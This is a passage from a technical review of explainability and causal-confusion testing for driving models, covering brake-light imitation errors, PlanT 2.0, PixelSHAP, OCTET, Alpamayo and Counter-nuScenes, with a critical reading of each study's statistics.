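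They then trained recent forecasters on such crowds, where the simulator provides the true effect of removing each neighbour. The forecasters' estimates of that effect had errors about ten times smaller for non-causal neighbours than for causal ones. Their main weakness was underestimating neighbours whose influence passes through someone else. The comparison flatters the forecasters a little, since there is less room for error when the true effect is zero, and simulated pedestrians are far simpler than traffic. The result is still a good reason to treat the 25% to 38% as an upper estimate of misplaced reliance.

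### Braking because the brake light is on

A forecaster can be right to use an irrelevant agent. Parked cars, for instance, are decent evidence of where the kerb runs. Similarly, a passenger who sees the brake light on the dashboard can correctly predict that the car will slow down. But a driver can't use that light to decide when to brake, because it comes on only after the driver brakes.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use the brake light to illustrate how an imitator can learn the wrong cause. One model sees the road and the dashboard, and another sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driver well. On the road, the model with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

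An open-loop test on recorded data cannot reveal the fault, because the human driver in the recording keeps supplying the right cue. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and ten stops, and the brake light follows the pedal with a delay of one frame. A model that copies the light is wrong for one frame at the start of each stop and one at the end, which makes 20 errors and an accuracy of 98%. Once the model drives, no human presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the model never brakes.

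The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also ran real ones. They added the previous action to the input of agents that learn simple control tasks and video games by imitation. In the game Pong, this lowered the error on held-out demonstrations and made the agent play worse. For driving, they cite an earlier comparison by other researchers in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*:

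| Model's input | Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted the recordings better and crashed about twice as often. This fits causal confusion well, though the comparison doesn't show which cue the model relied on. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats reliance on the previous action as a common form of the problem. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same symptom, low error on recordings followed by poor driving.

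To fix this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the network act and measuring its success. Attribution is an easier way to check for the fault before a road test, because covering the light in a recorded frame would change the first model's output and covering the pedestrian would not. But an engineer would have to think of testing the light, and a method that scores only road users would never include it.

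### Reliance on the wrong cues in newer models

PlanT 2.0 gives a real example of the brake-light problem. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, placed the ego vehicle behind an obstacle with oncoming traffic in the next lane, then rotated it by hand. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, despite the traffic. The expert in the training data pulled out only when the road was clear, so the model had learned to treat its own angle as evidence of a clear road. The researchers also tried adding the vehicle's current speed to the input, but left it out because driving got worse, which they attributed to causal confusion.

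The researchers also edited scenes with roadworks. When they moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around them as if they were in its own lane. When they deleted the cones but left the large warning sign, it planned to drive straight into the sign. Deleting objects alone would not have shown that the model ignored which lane the cones were in. Yet PlanT 2.0 had a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, the best of any learned planner in their comparison.

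*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CausalAgents deletions on newer forecasters. Deleting the non-causal agents changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, compared with 61.7% and 72.7% for the causal agents. These figures are lower than those from 2022, but they are weak evidence of progress because the researchers trained both models on a fifth of the data.

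Jost and colleagues also computed a Shapley value for each agent's effect on forecast accuracy. With QEANet, a forecaster for nuScenes, the average error was 1.116 m without any surrounding agents, 1.053 m with all of them, and 0.961 m with only those that had helped. They conclude that many agents mislead the model. The 0.961 m figure exaggerates this effect, because they used the recorded outcome to pick the helpful agents. Even if every agent changed the forecast at random, keeping only the changes that happened to reduce the error would lower the average. For MTR, keeping only the helpful agents made almost no difference (0.695 m, against 0.700 m with all agents), while removing all the agents raised the error to 0.893 m.

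More troublingly, when they trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random seeds, the five copies agreed on which agents were helpful hardly more often than they would by chance. A single copy was consistent when they ran it repeatedly, so the disagreement came from training. A faithful attribution for one copy may therefore be of little help in understanding the next version of the same model.

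As a remedy, Jost and colleagues added an information bottleneck, which penalises the network for passing on details about other agents that don't improve the forecast. The bottleneck reduced the effect of non-causal agents to 11.6% for MTR and 14.8% for EDA. The retrained copies of MTR still differed in which agents improved their forecasts, and the researchers say the bottleneck does not teach a model to distinguish causal agents from non-causal ones.

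These tests can delete or move only objects on the planner's input list. PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit roadside fences when oncoming cars strayed into its lane, because its input omitted the fences, although the expert it learned from had information about them. A planner that uses camera images can respond to a fence, but testing whether it does requires erasing the fence from the image.

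## Erasing objects from the camera image: PixelSHAP and Counter-nuScenes

Researchers who erase an object from a camera image, such as a fence, have to fill the space it occupied. They have tried plain patches and inpainting, and have also tried moving or restyling the object instead of removing it.

### PixelSHAP: covering objects and comparing answers

PixelSHAP explains the text that a vision-language model produces when someone shows it an image and asks a question. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, uses one network to find the objects and another to trace their outlines. The method then covers some of the objects, asks the same question about the altered image, and compares the new answer with the original one. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the value of a set $S$ of visible objects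 is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$v(S) = \cos\big(E(y),\, E(y_S)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the original answer, $y_S$ is the answer when only the objects in $S$ are visible, and $E$ is the embedding model. PixelSHAP estimates each object's Shapley value from $v$. It needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

Suppose the answer at the crossing is "Stop for the red light and the pedestrian". If either one is covered, the answer mentions only the other, and its similarity to the original is 0.8. If both are covered, the answer becomes "Drive on", with a similarity of 0.3. The pedestrian's Shapley value is then $\big((1 - 0.8) + (0.8 - 0.3)\big)/2 = 0.35$, and the light has the same value.

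PixelSHAP first covers each object on its own and then covers randomly chosen combinations, which avoids a run for every subset of the objects. Goldshmidt states that results from the single-object runs alone have a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values, but cites an earlier method for text prompts as the source. The figure may not hold for traffic, where redundant causes are common.

The number of extra combinations therefore matters. Goldshmidt's follow-up on driving, *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), gives two different figures for the total number of runs. One passage gives 100 to 300 runs for a scene with 10 to 15 objects, while another gives two to three runs per object, which would be 20 to 45 runs for the same scene.

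The shape of the patch also affects the result. A patch that follows an object's outline leaves a silhouette, which the model can often recognise. A rectangle hides the silhouette but may cover part of a neighbouring object. Goldshmidt prefers a rectangle with any neighbouring objects restored inside it. In a test on everyday photographs with GPT-4o, PixelSHAP ranked the expected object first in 60.6% of cases with this patch, 57.6% with the outline and 53.2% with the plain rectangle. The plain rectangle changed the model's answers the most, presumably because it hid the most, so a large change in output does not show that an object was removed cleanly.

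The driving test used 250 street images. Three annotators picked an object at random in each image and wrote a question that should require a model to use that object. The table shows how often each method gave that object the highest score. The second method in the table is a version of RISE that masks random sets of objects instead of random patches.

| Vision-language model | PixelSHAP | RISE with objects |
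|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.7% | 47.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 48.9% | 41.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | 55.8% | 44.8% |

Always choosing the largest object would have scored 38.4%, and always choosing the most central one 31.7%. PixelSHAP took 35 to 65 seconds per image and did worse in scenes with more than 15 objects.

These percentages measure plausibility, since even a faithful method fails an item whenever the model relied on a different object from the one the annotators picked. This may also explain some of the gap between the models, because GPT-4o and Gemini may have relied on the annotators' object more often than LLaVA. Goldshmidt draws that conclusion too, but the same percentage can't be used to evaluate both the model and the explanation.

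PixelSHAP also explains what a model writes, which may differ from how it would drive. Panda and colleagues point out that the text may stay the same while the trajectory changes. The reverse can also happen, as in the example above, where covering the pedestrian changes the answer but the car would stop either way.

### OCTET: searching for the edit that changes the decision

OCTET starts with a decision other than the one the model made and searches for a small edit to the scene that would produce it. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied it to a classifier that decides from a street image whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

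Their image generator builds a scene from up to 40 ellipses, called blobs, much like the one that Shi and colleagues used for semantic attribution. Each blob $k$ has spatial values $\phi_k$ (position, size, proportions and rotation) and style values $\psi_k$, which determine what it looks like. OCTET first finds the blob values that best reproduce the real image, $\phi^q$ and $\psi^q$. It then searches for new values that minimise

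$$L\big(M(G(\phi, \psi)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{k} \Big( \lVert \phi_k - \phi^q_k \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k - \psi^q_k \rVert_1 \Big)$$

$G$ is the generator, $M$ is the classifier, and $L$ is small when the classifier makes the target decision $y$. The sum penalises every change to a blob, with weight $\lambda$. Because it adds absolute differences, the search tends to change only a few blobs.

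These edits can reveal more than removing an object would. In one image, the classifier allowed a left turn. OCTET reversed that decision in one version by moving a yellow car to the left, and in another by adding a double line to the road. In a different scene, the classifier did not choose "stop" although the car in front appeared to be braking. Moving that car closer and making its brake lights clearer changed the decision. Turning on other cars' brake lights also changed it, which surprised the researchers.

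Zemni and colleagues tested whether such edits help people find a fault. They trained a classifier to judge whether the car could turn right and deliberately made it respond to cars on the left as well. Forty volunteers who knew some deep learning studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and half of them also saw OCTET's edited versions. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images without seeing edited versions.

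| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned the left side |
|---|---|---|
| With OCTET's edits (20 people) | 70% | 65% |
| Without (20 people) | 52.5% | 0% |

The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so participants could not do well just by knowing how to drive. The difference in predictions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028). For the last column, the researchers counted everyone who used the word "left" when describing the classifier. This measure is crude, but nobody in the control group used the word. The fault was known in advance, as with the coloured dots that researchers planted to test D-RISE, so the study is evidence that the edits were accurate as well as useful.

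GIFT, a later method from the same line of work, collects edits from many images, has a language model propose general explanations such as "dense traffic in the left lane", and tests each proposal by editing more images. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, reports that all participants found the fault with the help of GIFT, but does not give the number of participants.

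OCTET has to redraw the whole image before it can edit anything, and this alone can change the classifier's decision. Zemni and colleagues compared its decisions on the original and redrawn images and found that they matched in 91.3% of cases. Any method that edits images needs a check like this.

### The three parts of Alpamayo

OCTET needs a decision that can flip. A planner outputs a trajectory, which can change by any amount, so Panda and colleagues instead measured how far the trajectory moved when they erased an object. They tested Alpamayo 1, an open model that NVIDIA introduced as Alpamayo-R1. It works in three stages:

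1. A vision encoder with 27 blocks turns the camera images into tokens.
2. A language model with 36 layers, called Cosmos-Reason, combines these tokens with the car's recent motion and any text, such as a navigation instruction. It writes a reasoning trace and then a coded version of the trajectory.
3. A trajectory expert turns the language model's output into a precise path. It uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step.

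According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the expert works with an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 time steps, a tenth of a second apart. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into waypoints, which keeps the path physically possible. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025) lists 8.2 billion parameters for the language model and 2.3 billion for the expert. Together they are about 40,000 times the size of PilotNet.

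Later versions keep this design. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), released in March, lists a newer language model of the same size. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), released in August, has a language model with 32 billion parameters but an expert no larger than before. NVIDIA says it accepts up to seven cameras. Results for Alpamayo 1 may not apply to Alpamayo2 Super.

Two features of the design affect any removal experiment. The expert starts from random numbers, so the same image can produce different trajectories. The model also receives the car's recent motion, which doesn't change when an object is erased from the image. If a car has been standing at a crossing for two seconds and someone erases the red light, the model still receives the record of the car standing there, and it will barely respond if it relies heavily on that record.

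### How Counter-nuScenes measures a removal

In July 2026 Panda and colleagues published Counter-nuScenes, a set of 3,062 image pairs from 210 nuScenes scenes. From each scene they took the front-camera frame in which a detector found the most objects. Each frame contained 6 to 32 usable objects, with an average of about 15. A second network traced each object's outline, and Google's Gemini image editor erased the objects one at a time, producing one altered image per object.

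They ran Alpamayo 1 on the original and on every altered image. Each run produces $K$ sampled trajectories $\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_K$, and the researchers average them into a mean trajectory $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$. The average deviation (AD) and final deviation (FD) compare the mean trajectories with and without the object, over $T$ waypoints:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \bar{\mathbf{p}}^{\,\mathrm{var}}_t - \bar{\mathbf{p}}^{\,\mathrm{orig}}_t \big\rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{FD} = \big\lVert \bar{\mathbf{p}}^{\,\mathrm{var}}_T - \bar{\mathbf{p}}^{\,\mathrm{orig}}_T \big\rVert_2$$

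Suppose the car stays still when a pedestrian is present, and its three waypoints lie 1, 3 and 6 metres ahead when the pedestrian is removed. AD is $(1 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3.3$ metres and FD is 6 metres. This leave-one-out score is much like HOIST's removal score, except that it uses plain rather than squared distances and works on camera images.

AD and FD compare only averages, although Panda and colleagues call them measures of distributional shift. If half of the sampled trajectories stop at once and half go 20 metres when the cyclist is present, and all of them go 10 metres without the cyclist, the mean is 10 metres in both cases. AD is then zero, even though the cyclist changed every trajectory.

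### Which objects moved the trajectory

The table gives the mean deviations for every class with at least 15 objects. Panda and colleagues put the rest, such as stop signs and motorcycles, in a mixed group.

| Class | Objects | Mean AD (m) | Mean FD (m) | Share ranked first in their scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 1.889 | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 1.454 | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 1.419 | 16.4% |
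| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 1.399 | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 1.318 | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 1.022 | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.984 | 5.0% |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.759 | 0% |

Panda and colleagues highlight that traffic lights had a larger effect than cars or people despite taking up few pixels. They describe the effect of umbrellas as negligible, although it was four fifths as large as that of cars. They do not discuss fire hydrants, whose mean AD was higher than that of trucks, traffic lights or people. Seventeen hydrants are too few for a firm conclusion, but it would be odd if hydrants really affected a driving model more than pedestrians did.

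The last column supports a more cautious reading. With 210 first places for 3,062 objects, an object chosen at random would come first 6.9% of the time. Apart from a few classes with very few objects, only buses and trucks clearly exceeded that rate. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. People and traffic lights barely exceeded the rate, and cars fell below it.

Larger objects tended to have more influence. The highest-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, those ranked second 13,932, and those ranked below fifth fewer than 5,000. But the correlation between area and AD across individual objects was only 0.25, so a few very large objects probably account for much of the difference in the averages.

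The effect of size has two explanations. Large objects are often close to the car, so a planner should respond to them. Erasing a large object also requires the image generator to invent a large part of the picture. It might replace a bus with an empty street or with another car, and these would call for different plans. AD then measures the effect of the new background as well as that of the bus.

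Panda and colleagues also compared red and green traffic lights, although a colour test could classify only 119 of the 531 lights. Erasing a red light moved the trajectory by 0.758 m on average, while erasing a green one moved it by 0.229 m.

This result would be expected of a model that stops for red lights, but Panda and colleagues suggest that a car waiting at a red light has a more constrained trajectory, so removing an object there causes a larger shift. That reasoning would apply to any object in the scene. The paper does not report how the red light compares with the other objects in the same image, which would show whether the light itself matters. Junctions also often have several signals of the same colour, so erasing one may understate how much the model relies on the red light. Erasing all of them, or changing them to green, would be a better test.

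### Rankings that change with the random seed

Panda and colleagues ran the experiment three times, changing only the random seed. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact AD rank, and 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. An object's rank varied by an average of 4.7 places.

If the rankings in a scene with 15 objects were random, an object would have about a 7% chance of keeping its rank between two runs and a 0.4% chance of keeping it in all three. The paper does not define "kept" precisely. The 5.7% figure is far above chance if it means all three runs, but no better than chance if it means pairs of runs. An object in the top three would have a 20% chance of staying there between two runs and a 4% chance of staying there in all three, and 39.7% is well above both. The top of the ranking therefore contains some information, but an engineer who ran the test once could easily blame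 the wrong object.

Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. Redundancy probably contributes, because choosing the busiest frame from each scene made it more likely that several objects would call for the same action. But random sampling would change the objects' order between runs, while redundancy alone would not, since the images and the model stayed the same. The instability that Jost and colleagues found in QEANet, by contrast, came from training.

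The sampling noise depends on $K$, which the paper does not state. Suppose the sampled positions at some waypoint have a standard deviation of 1 metre along the road, and $K$ is 6. The difference between two independent means then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/6} = 0.58$ metres and a mean absolute value of 0.46 metres, even if the object has no effect. That is as large as the mean AD for a person. The real spread may be much smaller, and using the same seed for both images would cancel some of the noise, but noise could account for a large part of the scores.

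Averaging over hundreds of objects does not remove this noise, because AD is a distance and can't be negative. An object that the model ignores still gets a positive score whenever the two sets of samples differ. The class means may therefore differ partly because the classes appear in different places. Traffic lights stand at junctions, where the sampled trajectories are likely to vary more than on a straight road, so a traffic light could get a higher score than a car without having more influence on the model.

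Panda and colleagues also report that the top object in a scene had an AD 2.43 standard deviations above the scene's average, which they take to mean that some object usually has a disproportionate influence. But the largest of many random numbers is usually well above their average. The largest of 15 draws from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The paper's conclusion also conflicts with this interpretation, since it describes scenes in which no single part has a disproportionate effect.

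### What a control would show

Two controls would show how much of the deviation comes from the objects. One is to run the model on the unaltered image with different seeds and calculate the AD between runs. The other is to inpaint a patch of empty road or wall the size of an object and measure the AD as usual. This second control would also capture any effect of the editing itself, which Zemni and colleagues tested for by checking decisions on redrawn images.

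The Counter-nuScenes paper reports neither control. The first should require little extra work, since the three runs already included every original image. *Attention Is Not Relevance* used a similar noise check to set its thresholds for PlanT 2.0.

The paper's most striking accuracy result is hard to interpret without a control. Panda and colleagues measured the distance between the human driver's recorded trajectory and the closest of the model's samples, before and after erasing each object. Erasing the object reduced that distance in 1,468 of 2,975 cases (49.3%). They take this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the most safety-critical object.

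But about half of the removals would improve the result even if erasing an object had no effect and the samples varied at random. The paper also found almost no correlation (0.03) between AD and the change in accuracy among the objects with the highest AD. Some individual effects were large. In one scene, erasing one car brought the closest trajectory 2.49 m nearer to the recorded one, and erasing another brought it 1.90 m nearer. Those two cars are worth investigating, preferably with many more samples, but the overall figure of 49.3% is not evidence that the model relies on the wrong objects.

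NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)* lists four cameras over four time steps as the model's primary setting, but Panda and colleagues supplied a single still from the front camera and set the other cameras' images to zero. This made the experiment manageable, because an object has to be erased consistently from every camera and frame in which it appears. But black images are the kind of unnatural input that inpainting was supposed to avoid, and the model may have relied more on its motion history to compensate.

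A single still also doesn't show which way anyone is moving. When a pedestrian who had already crossed outranked one stepping into the car's path, the image may not have contained enough information to distinguish the person leaving the road from the one entering it. An engineer would need to repeat the test with the full camera input before treating this ranking as a fault in normal driving.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent:

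- The text says that 14.6% of top-three objects stayed in the top three. The table gives 39.7% and uses 14.6% for those that kept their exact rank.
- The text gives 5.6% for all objects that kept their rank, and the table gives 5.7%.
- Where the text should give the AD for buses, it has the placeholder "X, Y m".
- The dataset has 3,062 altered images, but the accuracy analysis covers 2,975 objects and does not explain the difference.
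- The paper describes 360 objects as the top 25% by AD, but they make up 12% of the 2,975.

None of these changes the overall picture, though they suggest that the paper needed another round of checking.

### Following a removal through the network

Panda and colleagues also measured where in Alpamayo 1 the effect of a removal appears. At each layer, they compared the vectors of internal values for the original and altered images using 1 minus cosine similarity, which is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. In the language model, the difference stayed flat for roughly the first 15 layers and then grew. By the last layer, it reached about 0.06 at the position of an erased bus and 0.02 for a truck, but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles.

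For buses, the difference also spread to the rest of the image. The researchers think this is because the model reinterprets the surroundings once a large vehicle is gone, but the invented background may partly explain it.

The last token passes a summary of the scene to the trajectory expert. The researchers divided the removals according to whether the change in this token was above or below the median, and whether the change in accuracy was above or below its own median:

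| Pattern | Change in the last token | Change in accuracy | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Large | Large | 33.0% |
| Transparent | Small | Small | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | Large | Small | 16.9% |
| Silent | Small | Large | 16.9% |

In the coupled pattern, removing the object affects the language model and, in turn, the trajectory, as happened for 62.9% of buses. In the transparent pattern, the removal has little effect on either. In the decoupled pattern, the removal affects the language model, but the trajectory stays about as accurate as before. In the silent pattern, the trajectory changes although the last token hardly does. Panda and colleagues suggest that the object's influence reaches the expert by another route.

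Half of all removals fall above each median by definition, so the coupled and transparent patterns must be equally common, and so must the decoupled and silent ones. The four shares therefore provide only one finding, which is that the two changes fell on the same side of their medians in 66% of removals, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. This suggests that the language model's response to a removal is only loosely linked to the change in trajectory.

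Sampling noise would also produce silent cases. If the expert's random starting numbers lead to a different trajectory, accuracy changes even though the last token is the same. The researchers also report that the expert amplified differences by a factor of more than 100 on average, and by over 1,000 in some silent cases. The factor is large partly because it is calculated by dividing by a near-zero change, and noise in the trajectory would inflate it further.

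The measurements from the vision encoder look unreliable. Panda and colleagues report differences, calculated as 1 minus cosine similarity, of around $-10^{-7}$ and conclude that the inpainted region is more self-consistent than the original. But cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the difference can't be negative. A value of $-10^{-7}$ is about the size of a rounding error in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Taken literally, it would mean that the encoder's output at that position didn't change when inpainting replaced a bus with street, which seems less likely than a measurement fault.

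Comparing internal values can't show which of them caused the trajectory to change, as the researchers acknowledge. Activation patching could test this by copying selected internal values from the run without the object into the run with it and checking whether the trajectory changes accordingly. The paper's introduction mentions the technique, but its results don't include such a test. The proposed second route would be much more convincing if, in the silent cases, patching the last token left the trajectory unchanged while patching other tokens moved it more than changing the seed does.

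## Using attribution to find and correct planner errors: two studies from 2026

Attributions can also help engineers look for and correct a planner's mistakes. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern of a planner's heatmap reveals a bad plan. Two months later, in *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) switched off three internal features of a planner that seemed to cause errors and measured how its driving changed.

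### Ranking regions across six cameras

Yang and colleagues studied the end-to-end planners BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, using their published weights. Each planner takes images from all six nuScenes cameras. The method divides every image into superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and pools the patches from all six images into one set $V$. A patch may be half a car or a piece of road, so the method scores regions rather than objects.

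It judges a set $S$ of regions in two ways. Let $\hat{y}$ be the trajectory for the full input and $\hat{y}(S)$ the trajectory when only the regions in $S$ are visible and a baseline value fills everything else. The sufficiency and necessity scores are

$$F_{\mathrm{suf}}(S) = -\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2, \qquad F_{\mathrm{nec}}(S) = \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2$$

Sufficiency reaches its maximum of zero when the regions in $S$ alone reproduce the plan. Necessity is high when removing those regions changes the plan a lot. $F(S)$ is the weighted sum of the two.

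The crossing shows why both scores are useful. If we use the car's speed in place of the trajectory and weight the two scores equally, $F$ is -10 with no regions selected, because a car that sees nothing drives on. For the model that stops for either the light or the pedestrian, selecting the light raises $F$ to 0, since the light alone stops the car but the car would also stop without it. Selecting the pedestrian as well raises $F$ to 10, because the car drives on when both are hidden. Adding the billboard doesn't change $F$. The gains are therefore 10, 10 and 0, whereas leave-one-out removal gave all three objects zero. The model that stops only for both gets the same gains, so these scores, like Shapley values, can't distinguish the two models.

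The method ranks the regions greedily. At each step it adds the region that raises $F$ the most, and the increase is that region's attribution. As with the greedy search for detectors, 100 regions take 5,050 evaluations, but here each evaluation runs the planner twice. To save time, Yang and colleagues merge neighbouring regions into groups, rank the groups, and then rank the regions inside each group with all the higher-ranked groups already selected. Ten groups of ten regions need 55 evaluations for the groups and 550 for the regions, or 605 in total. This order is less exact, because an irrelevant patch of road in the first group ranks above a traffic light in the second.

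Yang and colleagues compared this search with RISE, which uses random masks, and with EAGLE, which runs the full greedy search. They used insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 nuScenes samples:

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| | Coarse-to-fine | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
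| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| | Coarse-to-fine | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| | Coarse-to-fine | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

They conclude that their method is much closer to EAGLE than to RISE in faithfulness. That is true for BridgeAD and GenAD, but on UniAD its insertion score is only 0.041 above RISE's and 0.100 below EAGLE's. Their method and EAGLE also have an advantage over RISE because they pick regions by roughly the same changes in trajectory that the tests measure. All three methods hide regions in the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the planners may still be reacting to the filled-in areas.

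### Three statistics of a heatmap

To compare heatmaps across thousands of scenes, Yang and colleagues reduce each one to three numbers. They take the absolute value of the attribution at every pixel and divide by the total, which gives the share $p(c, u, v)$ of the pixel at position $(u, v)$ in camera $c$. They then compute the entropy $H$, the within-camera spatial variance $\sigma^2$ and the cross-camera Gini coefficient $G$:

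$$H = -\sum_{c,u,v} p \log p, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{c,u,v} p\, \lVert \mathbf{r}_{u,v} - \bar{\mathbf{r}}^{(c)} \rVert^2, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{c'} |m_c - m_{c'}|}{2C \sum_c m_c}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_{u,v}$ is the pixel's position, $\bar{\mathbf{r}}^{(c)}$ is the centre of the attribution in camera $c$, $m_c$ is that camera's total attribution and $C$ is the number of cameras. Entropy is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. Spatial variance is low when the attribution within each image is clustered. The Gini coefficient is high when a few cameras hold most of the attribution.

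Suppose the front camera has 50 units of attribution and the other five have 10 each. The front camera differs from each of the others by 40, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is $2 \times 5 \times 40 = 400$. The denominator is $2 \times 6 \times 100 = 1{,}200$, so $G$ is about 0.33. It would be 0 if all six cameras had equal shares and about 0.83 if one camera had all the attribution.

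Yang and colleagues reason that a robust plan draws on evidence from many places, so low entropy, low variance and a high Gini coefficient should be warning signs. This is debatable, because a car that brakes for a child directly ahead should depend heavily on one small region. The published results don't settle the matter, because the tables flip signs so that a higher number always means more risk. In their discussion of impacts, Yang and colleagues also list "spatially diffuse" reliance among the patterns that accompany risk, which is the opposite of what they expected for variance. The statistics may therefore predict errors for some reason other than over-reliance.

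### Predicting collisions and trajectory errors

The study measures risk in two ways. The first is the average distance between the planned trajectory and the human driver's. The second is whether the plan leads to a predicted collision, meaning the ego vehicle's outline would overlap an obstacle at any planned waypoint. Yang and colleagues fitted a regression on the three statistics for each measure.

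The attribution statistics were weakly related to trajectory error, with an average Spearman's correlation of 0.30. This measure compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For collisions, the statistics had an average AUROC of 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one, so guessing would score 0.5.

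| Predictors of a collision (AUROC) | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Attribution statistics, held-out scenes | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| The same statistics from RISE heatmaps | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Object layout | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Ten other scene measures | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Ten scene measures and attribution | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

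Yang and colleagues fitted the regression on a random 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times. The average stayed at 0.77, so the relationship isn't due to particular scenes. The average fell to 0.67 with RISE heatmaps. The most useful statistic was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD but spatial variance for GenAD, so an engineer would probably have to fit the warning score separately for each planner.

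Heatmaps might predict collisions only because busy streets produce different heatmaps. To test this, Yang and colleagues tried to predict collisions from the number of visible objects, how far they spread within each image and how unevenly they were distributed across the cameras. These controls scored only 0.55 to 0.64.

The ten further measures, which include the ego vehicle's speed and the number of objects within five metres, scored about 0.70 on BridgeAD and UniAD, better than the statistics from RISE. Adding the attribution statistics raised the score to about 0.80, which is the paper's best evidence that attribution adds information the other measures lack. The GenAD figure of 0.477 looks like a mistake, because speed alone scored 0.648 there, and a regression that includes speed should not do worse than chance on the data used to fit it.

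On UniAD, the ego vehicle's speed alone also had a correlation of 0.40 with the trajectory error, compared with 0.30 for all three attribution statistics together. Combining the ten measures with attribution gave a correlation of 0.48.

Yang and colleagues left out anything computed from the planned trajectory, such as its length or curvature, because they consider these near-substitutes for the error. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that attribution does more than describe the scene. But a warning system would already have the planned trajectory and could easily measure its length. Whether attribution would improve on a simple warning based on that length is still unknown, and this comparison matters most for practical use.

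### False alarms, delay and recorded traffic

Despite its AUROC of 0.77, the risk score would miss many of the worst plans and raise many false alarms. On held-out scenes, Yang and colleagues found that about 40% of the plans with the top 10% of risk scores were also among the 10% with the largest trajectory errors. Out of 1,000 plans, the system would flag 100, of which about 60 would be false alarms, and would miss about 60 of the worst 100. Flagging 200 plans would catch 61 to 64 of the worst, but nearly 140 of the flags would be false alarms.

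Collisions are presumably rarer than one plan in ten, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. Suppose 20 plans in 1,000 lead to a collision, and the risk scores of harmful and harmless plans follow normal distributions with equal variance. With an AUROC of 0.77, a threshold that catches 10 of the 20 would also flag about 145 harmless plans. Braking at every alarm would make the ride very uncomfortable and possibly endanger the vehicles behind.

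The method is also too slow for live warnings. Computing the heatmap for one plan takes 3 to 21 minutes, depending on the planner, and Yang and colleagues agree that the method can't yet run in real time. It is better suited to choosing recordings for engineers to review, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Reviewers would find four times as many large errors in the flagged tenth as in a random tenth.

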